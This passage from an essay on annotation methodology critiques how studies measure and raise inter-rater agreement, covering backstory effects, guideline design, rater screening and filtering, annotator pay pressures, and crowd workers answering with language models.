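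Pastor and Oostdijk overstate their case, though, when they write that the best and worst batches differ "solely" in their raters. The same team, raters 2, 3 and 4, produced alphas from .324 to .544 in different batches. Harder tweets could explain this range, and so could tiredness, since most raters found more than two hours of this work a day excruciating. Prevalence also affects alpha. This team agreed on fewer tweets in the batch with an alpha of .381 than in the batch with .324, so the answers in the .324 batch must have been more lopsided.

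Average alpha fell from .72 to .42 when rater 4 replaced rater 1. An alpha from two or three raters depends largely on who they are, so a difference between it and another study's alpha may reflect the raters rather than the task.

When a dataset identifies its raters only by number, a team can still look for groups in the ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calculates Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters on the items both have rated, treats 1 minus kappa as the distance between them, and uses a clustering algorithm to group nearby raters. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin texts, this sorted eleven raters into groups of three, three and five.

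Such groups can suggest distinct points of view but do not prove that they exist. The algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests, even from random ratings, and raters agree more within groups because it grouped them by agreement. A fair test would form the groups using half of the items, then compare agreement within and between groups on the other half. Researchers would also need to read the ratings, since a group may share a misunderstanding rather than an opinion.

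### The same dialogue with a different backstory

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of context by giving the same dialogue a positive or a negative backstory. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts d into the probability that a character gets the less favourable rating from the negative version, assuming normally distributed ratings. This is the same measure as in the table on AI images.

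| Rating | Cohen's d | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How problematic a turn is | .23 | .56 |
| Whether the character is a problematic communicator | .55 | .65 |
| How understandable the character's communication is | .61 | .67 |
| Whether the character means well or ill | .65 | .68 |
| Sympathy for the character | .92 | .74 |

A paragraph of backstory changed ratings of single turns about as much as Black and White raters differed in their ratings of AI images. It changed sympathy ratings far more. The number of observations in the tests suggests that Shen and colleagues first averaged each pair's ratings. If so, the effects on individual raters would be somewhat smaller.

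The turn-level result is also less certain than its p-value of .0002 suggests, because the test treats 1,085 turns as independent when turns from one conversation share a backstory and a pair of raters. If *m* turns come from each version and their ratings correlate at ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four to five turns per version and a correlation of .3, the variance doubles and the test statistic falls from 3.73 to about 2.6.

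Differences in strictness between raters are a bigger concern, because different people rated the two versions. By a rough calculation, the original statistic falls to about 2.4 if strictness accounts for a tenth of the variance in single ratings, and to about 1.9, just short of significance, if it accounts for a fifth. A multilevel model would suit these data. Homan and colleagues used one for DICES because each rating depends on both the rater and the conversation. The effect on sympathy is large enough to remain significant after such corrections.

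Shen and colleagues also tested whether backstories change judgments of a character's communication by changing sympathy. Positive backstories went with more sympathy (β = .31), and more sympathy went with lower ratings of problematic communication (β = −.46). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −.14. This fits their explanation, but each person gave both ratings in one sitting. Someone who first decides that a character communicates badly may then feel less sympathy, and this analysis can't rule that out.

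Backstory affects people's ratings, which shows that the ratings depend on what people believe about a relationship. Raters who see a dialogue without a backstory have to imagine one, and they may imagine different ones. Backstory can't explain disagreement between two people who read the same one.

In the group test, each dialogue has four raters, two for each backstory. Shen and colleagues could therefore measure directly how backstory affects agreement by comparing pairs of raters with the same backstory to pairs with different ones. They have published only the agreement between raters with the same backstory.

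### Ambiguity written into the dialogues

Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write ambiguity into the dialogues, and sharing a backstory did not remove all of it. One example in their prompt was "You look better in the other dress", which could be harmless from an honest friend but hurtful from a controlling partner.

The prompt for the backstories called for opposing interpretations of each conversation. It instructed GPT-4 to leave out the conversation itself and to show the relationship through events instead of describing it. A rater might learn that a mother has recently lost a friend, and then have to decide whether grief excuses what she says to her daughter. Two attentive raters can disagree about that. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, some of the disagreement therefore comes from the items, which lack the information to settle the rating, and some from the raters' own standards.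 An alpha of .44 on such material is weak evidence that the raters were careless.

### Why agreement was lower with positive backstories

Shen and colleagues suggest that cognitive dissonance lowered agreement, which can be partly tested using their published figures. Dissonance here would mean the discomfort of reconciling a hurtful remark with a character the rater has come to like.

If dissonance were the main cause, agreement should fall mostly on hurtful turns. Some types of remark fit this pattern. Agreement (F1) on which turns contained a demand fell from .442 with negative backstories to .159 with positive ones, perhaps because a demand from a loving parent can seem like concern. But agreement also fell for all five types of unproblematic remark, including expressions of empathy (.515 to .370) and statements of need (.306 to .160), and dissonance about conflict does not explain why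 raters agreed less about remarks that both considered harmless.

Their other suggestion, that raters' interpretations varied more, could explain the wider drop, but so could two more ordinary causes. Positive backstories made turns seem less problematic, which would make the ratings more lopsided. By the earlier estimate, this accounts for a little under half of the fall in alpha. The two conditions also had different raters, and the enthymeme study shows how much that can matter, although chance differences should be smaller with dozens of raters than with three.

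Shen and colleagues used separate sets of raters for the positive and negative backstories so that nobody would see both versions of a dialogue. They could have ensured this by giving each rater positive backstories for some dialogues and negative ones for others. The same people would then have produced both alphas, and a difference between the alphas would be much better evidence of the backstories' effect.

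## Writing guidelines: how they raise agreement and what that can cost

Detailed guidelines usually raise agreement among raters. But raters can follow a bad rule as consistently as a good one, so a higher alpha after a team rewrites its guidelines doesn't mean the ratings have become more valid.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Prescriptive guidelines tell raters to apply one stated standard regardless of their own views, while descriptive guidelines ask for those views. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) proposed this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They consider neither kind better and want teams to choose one deliberately, according to what the ratings are for.

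A company that removes abusive posts needs prescriptive guidelines because it has to treat similar posts alike. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from a 300-page document, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. When raters disagree under such guidelines, either a rater has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, and the team can fix either problem.

A researcher who wants to know how readers react to a quarrel needs descriptive guidelines. Disagreement is then part of the result, and a low alpha reflects the question being asked more than the quality of the data. This approach requires more raters. Röttger and colleagues think that representing a population's views of a single item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and cite a study that collected ratings from 641 people on 15 items.

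The same topic can call for either kind of guideline. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, imagines a team studying hatred of sexual minorities on social media. To build a moderation system, the team should write rules based on local law and give raters reference examples. To study the range of opinion, it can ask raters whether a text is hateful "in your opinion". But those answers would be poor training data for a system meant to catch only explicit abuse, since some raters will also have marked implicit abuse.

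*Words Like Knives* mixes the two approaches. Shen and colleagues defined a problematic turn as one that could harm the listener, which suggests a common standard. But their main question, how backstories change people's perceptions, calls for personal reactions. They then averaged the ratings into reference labels, as if there were one standard. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the approaches because the resulting data neither capture the range of opinion properly nor reflect one rule applied consistently.

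### The experiment with 200 posts

To show how much guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. All three groups judged the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9 | .20 |
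| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | .78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5 | .15 |

With 4,000 ratings in each group, alpha would be practically the same as Fleiss' kappa. Prevalence doesn't explain the jump, because the published figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups (.67, .71 and .68).

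The control group is the most informative part of the design. These raters answered the same question as the prescriptive group and had a one-sentence definition of hate speech as speech that is abusive and targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. They still agreed no better than people giving their personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Evidently, each rater still had to decide what "abusive" means. Many rating studies give their raters little more than a definition like this. However, the researchers asked only the prescriptive group to set personal feelings aside, which may account for some of its higher agreement.

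The size of the effect probably depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts that had split three earlier raters two to one. On ordinary posts, the descriptive group would have agreed more and had less room to improve.

The experiment doesn't show that the guidelines set the right standard. Agreement could have been just as high if they had said that every post with a racial slur is hateful, or that no such post is. The majority of earlier raters had called exactly half of the posts hateful. In the new ratings, kappa and percent agreement together imply that one of the two answers received only 17 to 21 percent of ratings in each group. At least three ratings in ten therefore differed from the earlier majority's label, even in the group with a kappa of .78. The earlier labels aren't necessarily right either, but someone who saw only the .78 would not know that other raters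 had judged the posts so differently.

### Later tests

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) made a similar comparison with 400 tweets from the same source. Two students judged without criteria whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Two others used a points system, in which a tweet was toxic only if it targeted other people and was aggressive enough. An insult or swear word scored one point, and a command or ironic remark scored half a point.

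Cohen's kappa was .52 between raters without the criteria, .75 between raters with them, and .29 to .40 between raters from different conditions. Applying Wong and colleagues' correction for unreliability gives a normalised value of about .55, whereas we would expect 1 if both pairs were measuring the same thing. Part of the gap may come from the raters, since there were only two per condition and both of those with criteria were linguistics students.

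Hou concludes that criteria improve validity as well as reliability, but the comparison provides no evidence about validity. Under this points system, "Do what you like, I'm used to being alone" would probably not count as toxic, however much it hurt the listener, because it contains no insult.

Recent tests on AI output give similar reasons for caution. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters compared pairs of responses using scoring criteria written by either people or Google's Gemini. With Gemini's criteria, the raters chose the correct response only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83 percent with the human criteria to 54 percent with the generated ones.

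Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five language models as raters. They found the clauses in a set of instructions that divided the models most and had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify them. On news summaries, alpha rose from .58 to .65, but the models' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses raised alpha much less, so clarifying the contested clauses did increase agreement among the models. Alpha did not clearly improve on medical conversations or chat dialogues.

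Neither study randomly assigned people to prescriptive or descriptive guidelines for rating AI text, so Röttger and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence on how guidelines affect human raters.

### What a briefing clarifies

Teams often hold a meeting when agreement is low. Pérez and Parapar (2023) describe one in *DepreSym*, a study of sentences from Reddit. A psychologist and two computer scientists judged whether each sentence revealed something about the writer's own state in relation to a symptom of depression. For loss of energy, "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting for me right now" counts, but a general remark that low electrolytes can make people tired does not.

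After the raters had labelled sentences for three of the 21 symptoms, mean alpha was .32. They met to resolve ambiguities, then labelled the same sentences again, and alpha rose to .51. Over all 21 symptoms it was .60.

The whole increase can't be attributed to the briefing, because the raters were seeing the sentences for the second time and could no longer answer "undecided". The .60 is more encouraging because it includes 18 symptoms that the raters had not yet labelled when they met, though those symptoms may have been easier to label. A second group that relabelled the sentences without a meeting would have shown how much the briefing contributed.

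Even a real increase in alpha could have two explanations. The meeting may have clarified the task, for example for a rater who had overlooked the rule about general remarks. Or it may only have made the ratings more uniform, if the computer scientists deferred to the psychologist on whether a bitter joke shows pessimism.

Removing ambiguity can raise agreement without anyone changing their opinion. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), Fleiss' kappa was .12 when raters judged how ambiguous sentences related to other sentences, and .67 when they judged versions with the ambiguity removed. Most of the raters could see every legitimate reading, so they had disagreed mainly because the task allowed only one answer. Going back to the source can also help. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), many unclear items became clearer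 when a group reviewed the original audio, although there was rarely one definitive answer.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement. Their raters judged how similar two words were and how toxic online comments were, using a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, extra context reduced uncertainty by 21 percent for word pairs and 26 percent for comments. Adding context to every item, however, increased disagreement by 2 and 4 percent. For the tenth of items with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22 percent for word pairs but only 11 percent for comments. Perhaps people can agree on the meaning of "similar" more easily than on standards for offence.

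A team can check what its meeting achieved by giving the written guidelines and new items to raters who did not attend. If the newcomers agree with the original raters as well as the original raters agree with each other, the guidelines contain the standard the original raters use. If they don't, the original raters probably share a habit that nobody wrote down. This may have happened in the Estonian study, where two returning raters agreed well with each other on contested texts but less well with a newcomer.

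### Units, scales, examples and order

The amount of text raters judge at a time also affects agreement. The researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about trial transcripts chose longer passages to raise agreement, but could then no longer count how often claims were repeated. In a quarrel, the same change would make saying "you never call me" once count the same as saying it five times. A team could keep the longer passages and have raters count repetitions separately.

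Longer units help when raters notice the same fault but place it in different turns. They can lower alpha when raters disagree about whether there is a fault at all. Suppose messages like the "mostly harmless" ones, with 80 percent agreement and an alpha of .22, are grouped into tens, and a group counts as harmful if it contains at least one harmful message. If the disagreements are scattered at random and neither rater is stricter, alpha falls to about .11.

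The number of scale points has a similarly mixed effect. Merging points can't lower percent agreement, but it can lower alpha. In the earlier example of 100 items on a 4-point scale, nominal alpha was .73. If all 20 disagreements are between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, merging each of these pairs raises alpha to 1. If they are between 1 and 4 or between 2 and 3, the same merging lowers alpha to .60. The team also loses the distinction between the merged points. This might be a small loss for "not problematic at all" and "not really problematic", two labels that Shen and colleagues used in their instructions to language models.

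Research on human raters has not settled whether scales with more points are better, according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, though the verbal labels at the ends were identical. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored 150 items on three numerical scales, and their scores matched those of language models best on the scale from 0 to 5. This is useful for comparing people with models, but it doesn't establish that people agree best with one another on that scale.

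Worked examples can show raters where the points on a scale lie. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave language models three sample essays and extra context to use when scoring student essays. For the ideas in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from .47 to .55. The same changes did not help Meta's Llama 3.1, and they lowered its correlation on word choice from .55 to .51.

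Examples also teach raters a standard, which may be what a study is meant to observe. Shen and colleagues told language models that "You should spend more time at home with me" is a 4 from a controlling speaker and a 2 from a grieving one. Giving human raters this example would probably raise their agreement, but it would also tell them how much a backstory should change their ratings, which the study set out to discover.

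A "cannot tell" option gives raters an alternative to guessing, but its effect on alpha depends on how the team treats those answers. Suppose two raters use "harmful" and "harmless" equally often and disagree on 20 of 100 items, for an alpha of .60. If one of them had chosen "cannot tell" on ten of the disputed items and the team dropped those, alpha would be about .78, even though the ratings of the other 90 items would be the same. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harm in AI counselling, excluded neutral verdicts before comparing two experts with a language model, which left 86 items for testing the model against the experts' consensus. A team that excludes such answers should report how many there were and also calculate alpha with "cannot tell" as a category.

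The order of questions can also change ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3 percent when it followed a question about offensive language. In *Words Like Knives*, raters judged the whole conversation before its individual turns, so their sympathy for a character may have influenced the turn ratings. Reversing the order for half the raters would have tested this.

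If every rater sees the items in the same order, any order effects are shared and can inflate agreement. For example, a shocking dialogue may make the next one seem mild to everybody. Shuffling the dialogues for each rater turns this shared bias into disagreement, so alpha may fall even though the average ratings become more trustworthy. (The turns within a dialogue obviously have to stay in order.)

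### A vague and a precise question about blame

Suppose a study asks about the mother and daughter in the simulated argument: "Who is to blame for this argument?" Raters would have to decide for themselves what this means. Here is a more precise version:

> How much blame does the mother deserve for what she says to her daughter in this conversation? Use the backstory to understand what she means and why she says it, but do not add blame for things she did earlier. Judge her separately from her daughter, since both may deserve blame, or neither. Give your own view from 1 (none) to 4 (a great deal), or choose "not enough information".

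If raters follow these instructions, the precise version should have the following effects.

| Why two raters disagree | Effect of the precise version |
|---|---|
| One blames whoever started the argument, and the other blames whoever made it worse | Removed |
| One counts the mother's earlier behaviour against her | Removed |
| One divides a fixed amount of blame between the two women | Removed |
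| They make different guesses about what "Like last time?" refers to | Reduced, because raters can say that information is missing |
| One has a higher threshold for "a great deal" | Remains |
| One thinks that grief excuses putting pressure on a daughter | Remains |
| One thinks that a grown daughter owes a lonely mother her company | Remains |

The different thresholds are a nuisance, and examples from unrelated quarrels might bring them closer together. The last two disagreements are about values. A rule that grief never reduces blame would remove one of them. A company might reasonably want that rule in a conduct policy, but in a study of how backstories affect blame, it would make raters ignore part of what the study is testing.

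This way of writing a question follows *Hate Speech Criteria*, in which Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) build definitions from separate criteria, such as the target group and the likely consequences. They argue that even a team that wants many viewpoints should state which criteria it wants them on. They don't expect a clear definition to end disagreement, since courts also struggle to apply hate speech law consistently, but they think it can limit disagreement to borderline cases.

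Separate criteria also make it easier to locate problems. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) replaced a single label for persuasive claims in commercial documents with nine yes-or-no questions. A few of the questions caused most of the instability. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, so raters forced to choose a single label would often have disagreed just because several labels applied. For each question, Rair and colleagues looked only at sentences where enough raters had answered yes. Otherwise, a rarely used criterion would look reliable just because everyone keeps answering no.

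### When to stop revising

A team should stop revising its guidelines when the remaining disagreement concerns the values that the study set out to measure. After each pilot round, it can check by asking raters to explain their ratings on a sample of disputed items. If the team can settle a dispute without telling raters what to value, it should revise the guidelines. In the study of blame, the team should revise them if raters disagree about whether the mother's past behaviour counts, but not if they disagree about whether grief excuses her. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between disagreement that obscures what a task is measuring and valid disagreement on subjective questions.

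With prescriptive guidelines, the people responsible for the policy also have to settle disputes about values, but they can't anticipate every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that raters must use their own discretion when principles conflict or when none of them favours either response. If a policy prohibits threats but permits jokes, for instance, somebody has to decide whether joking threats are allowed. A priority rule can settle that conflict. More rules may not help when raters disagree even though all the principles favour the same answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) attributes these disagreements to raters misreading or ignoring the text, which calls for training instead.

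Reaching a target alpha is a poor reason to stop training raters. *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech on Twitter, had teams of three raters label 100 posts at a time under prescriptive guidelines until alpha reached .7. Repeating the rounds made sense because they were meant to give raters practice in applying one standard, but a team can also pass such a test by luck. If two raters with a true alpha of .60 label 100 posts, choosing between two equally common answers, they will score at least .70 in about one round in ten. Over five rounds, they have roughly a 40 percent chance of passing at least once without having improved. A team that trains its raters this way should measure alpha again on a new batch after they pass, and publish that figure.

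## Screening raters and filtering ratings

Raters may ignore even good guidelines, so most teams also screen their raters or discard some of the ratings. There is no standard way to do this. James cites a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues that found inconsistent quality control. The choice of controls matters for alpha because some remove careless ratings, while others remove disagreement whatever its cause.

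### Controls before and during rating

On crowdsourcing platforms, teams usually begin by filtering recruits, for example by requiring a minimum approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients approved. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recruited from two platforms and accepted only US residents with an approval rate above 98 percent on both. On Mechanical Turk, 41 percent of participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together. No participants came from such addresses on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers.

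Some teams then give raters a qualification test on sample items before the real task. If the guidelines are prescriptive, the rules determine the correct answers. There is no correct answer for how much sympathy a rater feels, so a test can only check whether the rater has understood the task, for example by asking which character is the mother. If the team uses its own sympathy ratings as the answer key, it will select raters who share its tastes, and alpha will be high for that reason.

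Attention checks, such as "choose 'disagree' on this line", catch people who aren't reading, but language models pass them easily. An open question can help identify participants who use a model. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using a language model, 16 named a scientist, including six who named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 did.

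Teams also mix in items with a clear answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label quotes from community conversations by theme. For one set of quotes, they first ran a pilot with 15 raters on a sample and picked four checks on which 13 or 14 of the raters had agreed. Raters in the main study failed 11.6 percent of these checks. That is close to the 7 to 13 percent of pilot raters who had disagreed, so many of the failures may not have been due to carelessness.

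If attentive raters have a 10 percent chance of failing each check, about one in five will fail at least one of two checks. It is safer to use ten checks and remove raters who fail four or more. With yes-or-no checks, this would exclude about 1 percent of attentive raters and 83 percent of raters who answer at random.

Check items also have to resemble the rest of the material. Two of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that unrepresentative ones will systematically miss problems. In a study of quarrels, for example, using a vicious insult and a remark about the weather as check items would expose a rater who clicks at random, but not one who reacts only to swear words.

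Time limits catch people who click without reading, but they are less useful against people who copy answers from a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers in their data treated unusually fast completion as a sign of them. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected model users took longer than the others (a median of 607 seconds against 372), although the difference was not statistically significant.

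Repeating a few items measures a rater's retest consistency, though only within one session. The team should repeat items on which ratings vary. When 80 percent of all ratings are at the mildest point of a 4-point scale, a rater who answers at random in those proportions will repeat their own rating about 65 percent of the time.

### How careless ratings lower alpha

Suppose a share *p* of raters answer at random but use each rating as often as the attentive raters do, and the team pairs raters at random. Both members of a pair are attentive with probability (1 − *p*)², and those pairs disagree at the usual rate, $D_o$. Every other pair contains at least one random rating, so it disagrees at the chance rate, $D_e$. The observed disagreement becomes

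$$D_o' = (1-p)^2 D_o + \left[1-(1-p)^2\right] D_e$$

Expected disagreement stays the same, because each rating is as common as before. Dividing by $D_e$ and subtracting from 1 gives

$$\alpha' = (1-p)^2\,\alpha$$

If 20 percent of raters answer at random, alpha falls to 64 percent of its value, so .69 becomes .44. If 30 percent do, .69 becomes .34, and these happen to be the two alphas for problematic turns in *Words Like Knives*. Shen and colleagues describe too few controls to rule out this much careless rating.

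Raters can be careless in different ways, and percent agreement helps narrow down which. The table assumes a 4-point scale on which attentive raters choose the mildest point 80 percent of the time and divide their remaining ratings equally among the other three. Alpha uses the nominal difference function.

| What a careless fifth of raters do | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all raters are attentive) | 89 | .69 |
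| Answer at random in the same proportions as the others | 81 | .44 |
| Answer at random, using all four points equally | 66 | .31 |
| Always choose the mildest point | 87 | .54 |

A rater who picks evenly at random from four scale points will disagree with any other rater about three-quarters of the time. If the agreement of .80 that Shen and colleagues report counts only exact matches, at most 14 percent of their ratings with negative backstories could have come from such raters, even if all the other raters agreed perfectly. Careless raters who mostly chose the mildest point would be much harder to detect.

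### Removing raters who disagree

After collecting ratings, a team may remove the raters who disagree most with the rest. The team's reasoning is circular if it then cites the higher alpha as evidence that it removed the right people.

Suppose five raters judge 100 turns as harmful or harmless, using both answers about equally often. Four of them share a standard. Each of the four differs from the other three on a separate set of five turns, so any two of them disagree on ten. Ruth, the fifth rater, agrees with the majority on those 20 turns but contradicts all four on 25 of the remaining 80, so she disagrees with each of them on 30 turns.

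| Raters included | Average disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 18% | .64 |
| Without Ruth | 10% | .80 |

Removing Ruth takes the data from below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions to his standard for reliance.

Removing Ruth's ratings raises alpha from .64 to .80 whether she was careless or sincerely disagreed with the other raters. If she rated 50 turns by tossing a coin, she would have contradicted the others on about 25 of them, and the team has removed noise. But she may believe that a grown daughter owes a lonely mother her company, and so see no harm in 25 appeals to family duty that the others call harmful. If one reader in five shares that view, the team has deleted it from the data and will now report 25 disputed turns as unanimously harmful.

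The team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the other raters. In a retest, Ruth would change about 25 of her ratings if she were tossing coins, but few if she had firm views. Reading the disputed turns also helps, because disagreements caused by coin tosses would be scattered over all kinds of remark, while those caused by a view about family duty would show up mainly in remarks about duty.

When only two raters judge each item, as in *Words Like Knives*, a disagreement does not show which rater is the outlier. A team could compare how much each rater disagrees, on average, with their various partners, but each rater in that study judged only about five conversations.

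### Predicting a rater's own ratings

Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, try to avoid this circularity by checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. They give Mistral-7B-instruct, a small language model, ten of a rater's own labels as examples and have it predict the rest. If the predictions have a low F1 score against the rater's actual labels, they classify the rater as inconsistent and remove all of that person's ratings.

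They tested this on two collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness. At an F1 cutoff of .45, the method kept about 70 percent of raters in one collection and 55 percent in the other. They then had Mistral predict the combined labels of the remaining Democrats, Republicans and Independents. For comparison, they filtered raters with CrowdTruth, which scores people largely by how well they agree with others.

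| Collection | F1 after CrowdTruth | F1 after ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity Ratings | .64 to .67 | .67 to .70 |
| VOICED | .44 to .45 | .56 to .62 |

This result is weaker than it looks because Dutta and colleagues remove the raters whose ratings Mistral can't predict, then find that Mistral predicts the remaining raters' ratings better. Some improvement would be likely even if the removed raters had been perfectly conscientious.

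An individual rater's score is also unreliable. The Toxicity Ratings sample consists of sets of 20 comments, so only ten labels remain for testing a person who rated one set. The score also depends on the choice of model. Dutta and colleagues had different models each flag the less predictable half of the raters, and the reported overlaps imply that any two models shared 75 to 81 percent of the people they flagged, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

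Some of their examples of inconsistency are convincing, such as a rater who labeled "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive but didn't label a crude sexual joke offensive. Another example is doubtful. A rater saw two comments opposing government control of abortion and labeled only one offensive. The one labeled offensive also expressed reservations about abortion and mocked the protests, while the other insulted religious conservatives. A firm supporter of abortion rights might well label them this way every time.

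Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot robustly distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency. The method is useful for choosing whose ratings to read first, but too weak to justify removing 30 to 45 percent of raters automatically.

### Modelling groups of raters

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, start from the raters' backgrounds. Older statistical models, such as MACE, assume that each item has one correct label and estimate how often each rater gives it. NUTMEG instead estimates a separate label for each group of raters. With $T_{ik}$ as group *k*'s label for item *i*, the rating by a group member *j* is

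$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} T_{ik} & \text{with probability } \theta_j \\ \text{a draw from rater } j\text{'s own habits} & \text{with probability } 1-\theta_j \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the rater's competence, and "habits" means how often the rater picks each rating when not judging the item properly. The model estimates the group labels and the competences together, so when Ruth sees no harm in appeals to duty, her ratings raise her estimated competence if others who share her background agree and lower it if they don't.

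Real datasets don't include raters' true competence, so Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority and 20 percent in a minority, labelling 500 items with five ratings per item. They varied how often the groups held different opinions and how often raters answered at random. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated with the true values at .81 on average, compared with .58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, while the older models missed more of them as the groups diverged.

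The labels of small minority groups are still hard to recover. Five ratings per item were enough to recover 92 percent of the minority's labels when it made up 30 percent of raters, but a 10 percent minority would have needed more than 15 ratings per item for the same accuracy. If five raters are drawn at random for each item and the minority makes up 20 percent of raters, about a third of items have no minority rater.

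The simulation also favours NUTMEG because it is built on the model's assumption that attentive members of a group always agree. Real groups are much less uniform. Black raters, for instance, split 70 to 30 over the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", and NUTMEG would treat one side as having failed to give the group's label. Ivey and colleagues found that the model overestimates how often groups disagree with each other when such disagreement is rare. This is a concern because demographics usually explain little of the variation in ratings.

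Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings by training classifiers on its labels and comparing the classifiers' predictions with the ratings of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, these classifiers matched each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on MACE's labels or on the unfiltered ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference.

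### Refusing to pay for disagreement

Harvey and colleagues take their account of managers who withheld pay over low agreement from *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That paper draws on nine months of fieldwork among people in China who prepare training data for AI, and attributes damage to their health and finances to clients' demands for accuracy.

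*Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from this research, describes how those demands reach the workers. Clients typically required accuracy above 95 percent, and one worker mentioned targets of 98 and 99 percent. Reviewers, quality inspectors and the client's staff checked the work in turn. Managers enforced the standard with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining.

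These targets measure agreement with a reviewer, so they are only indirect evidence of how managers react to a low alpha. But on a subjective question, a rater can hardly reach 98 percent agreement without learning to guess the reviewer's answer. Agreement then rises because raters have stopped giving their own judgment.

Rejections can also affect later studies by lowering workers' approval rates. A worker who has had three of 100 tasks rejected has an approval rate of 97 percent, and a filter requiring 98 percent will exclude them. If clients reject work for disagreeing with the majority, the next team recruits from a pool that has already lost some dissenters, and it cannot detect this with any control in its own study.

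Researchers may also penalize people on weak evidence of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen model-written answers, of whom 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment. Besides speed, the signs of AI use they cited most often were an AI-like writing style and overly fluent or generic answers. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers judged by eye which participants had used a model, with an alpha of .72. They missed 11 people whose use was revealed by copying and pasting or by their own admission, and suspected six who showed neither sign.

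### Raters who answer with a language model

In surveys Xu and Malkin ran in July and August 2025, 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer, judging by copying and pasting or their own admissions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports, based on keystroke records, that about 9 percent of 928 Prolific participants that summer submitted text they probably had not written themselves.

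Programs that complete a whole survey unaided seem to be rarer. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* described a study that found little sign of them on most platforms but flagged 16 percent of the data from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so inconsistent that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

*Words Like Knives* also used Mechanical Turk, but possibly at a different time and with different filters, so none of these rates can be applied to it directly.

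None of these studies compares alpha with and without secret model use, but a calculation like the one for random raters shows what could happen. Suppose a share *q* of raters paste each item into a chatbot. Let *c* be the chance-corrected agreement between the chatbot and a person, and *s* the agreement between two chatbot answers to the same item. If people and chatbots use each rating equally often, then

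$$\alpha' = (1-q)^2\alpha + 2q(1-q)\,c + q^2 s$$

When a rater answers at random, *c* and *s* are both 0. The table assumes an alpha of .44 between people and an *s* of .80, which is within the range Shvets found when language models repeated their labels.

| Share of raters using a chatbot | Alpha if the chatbot agrees with people as well as they agree with each other (*c* = .44) | Alpha if it agrees with them less (*c* = .20) |
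|---|---|---|
| None | .44 | .44 |
| 9% | .44 | .40 |
| 50% | .53 | .41 |
| 84% | .69 | .63 |

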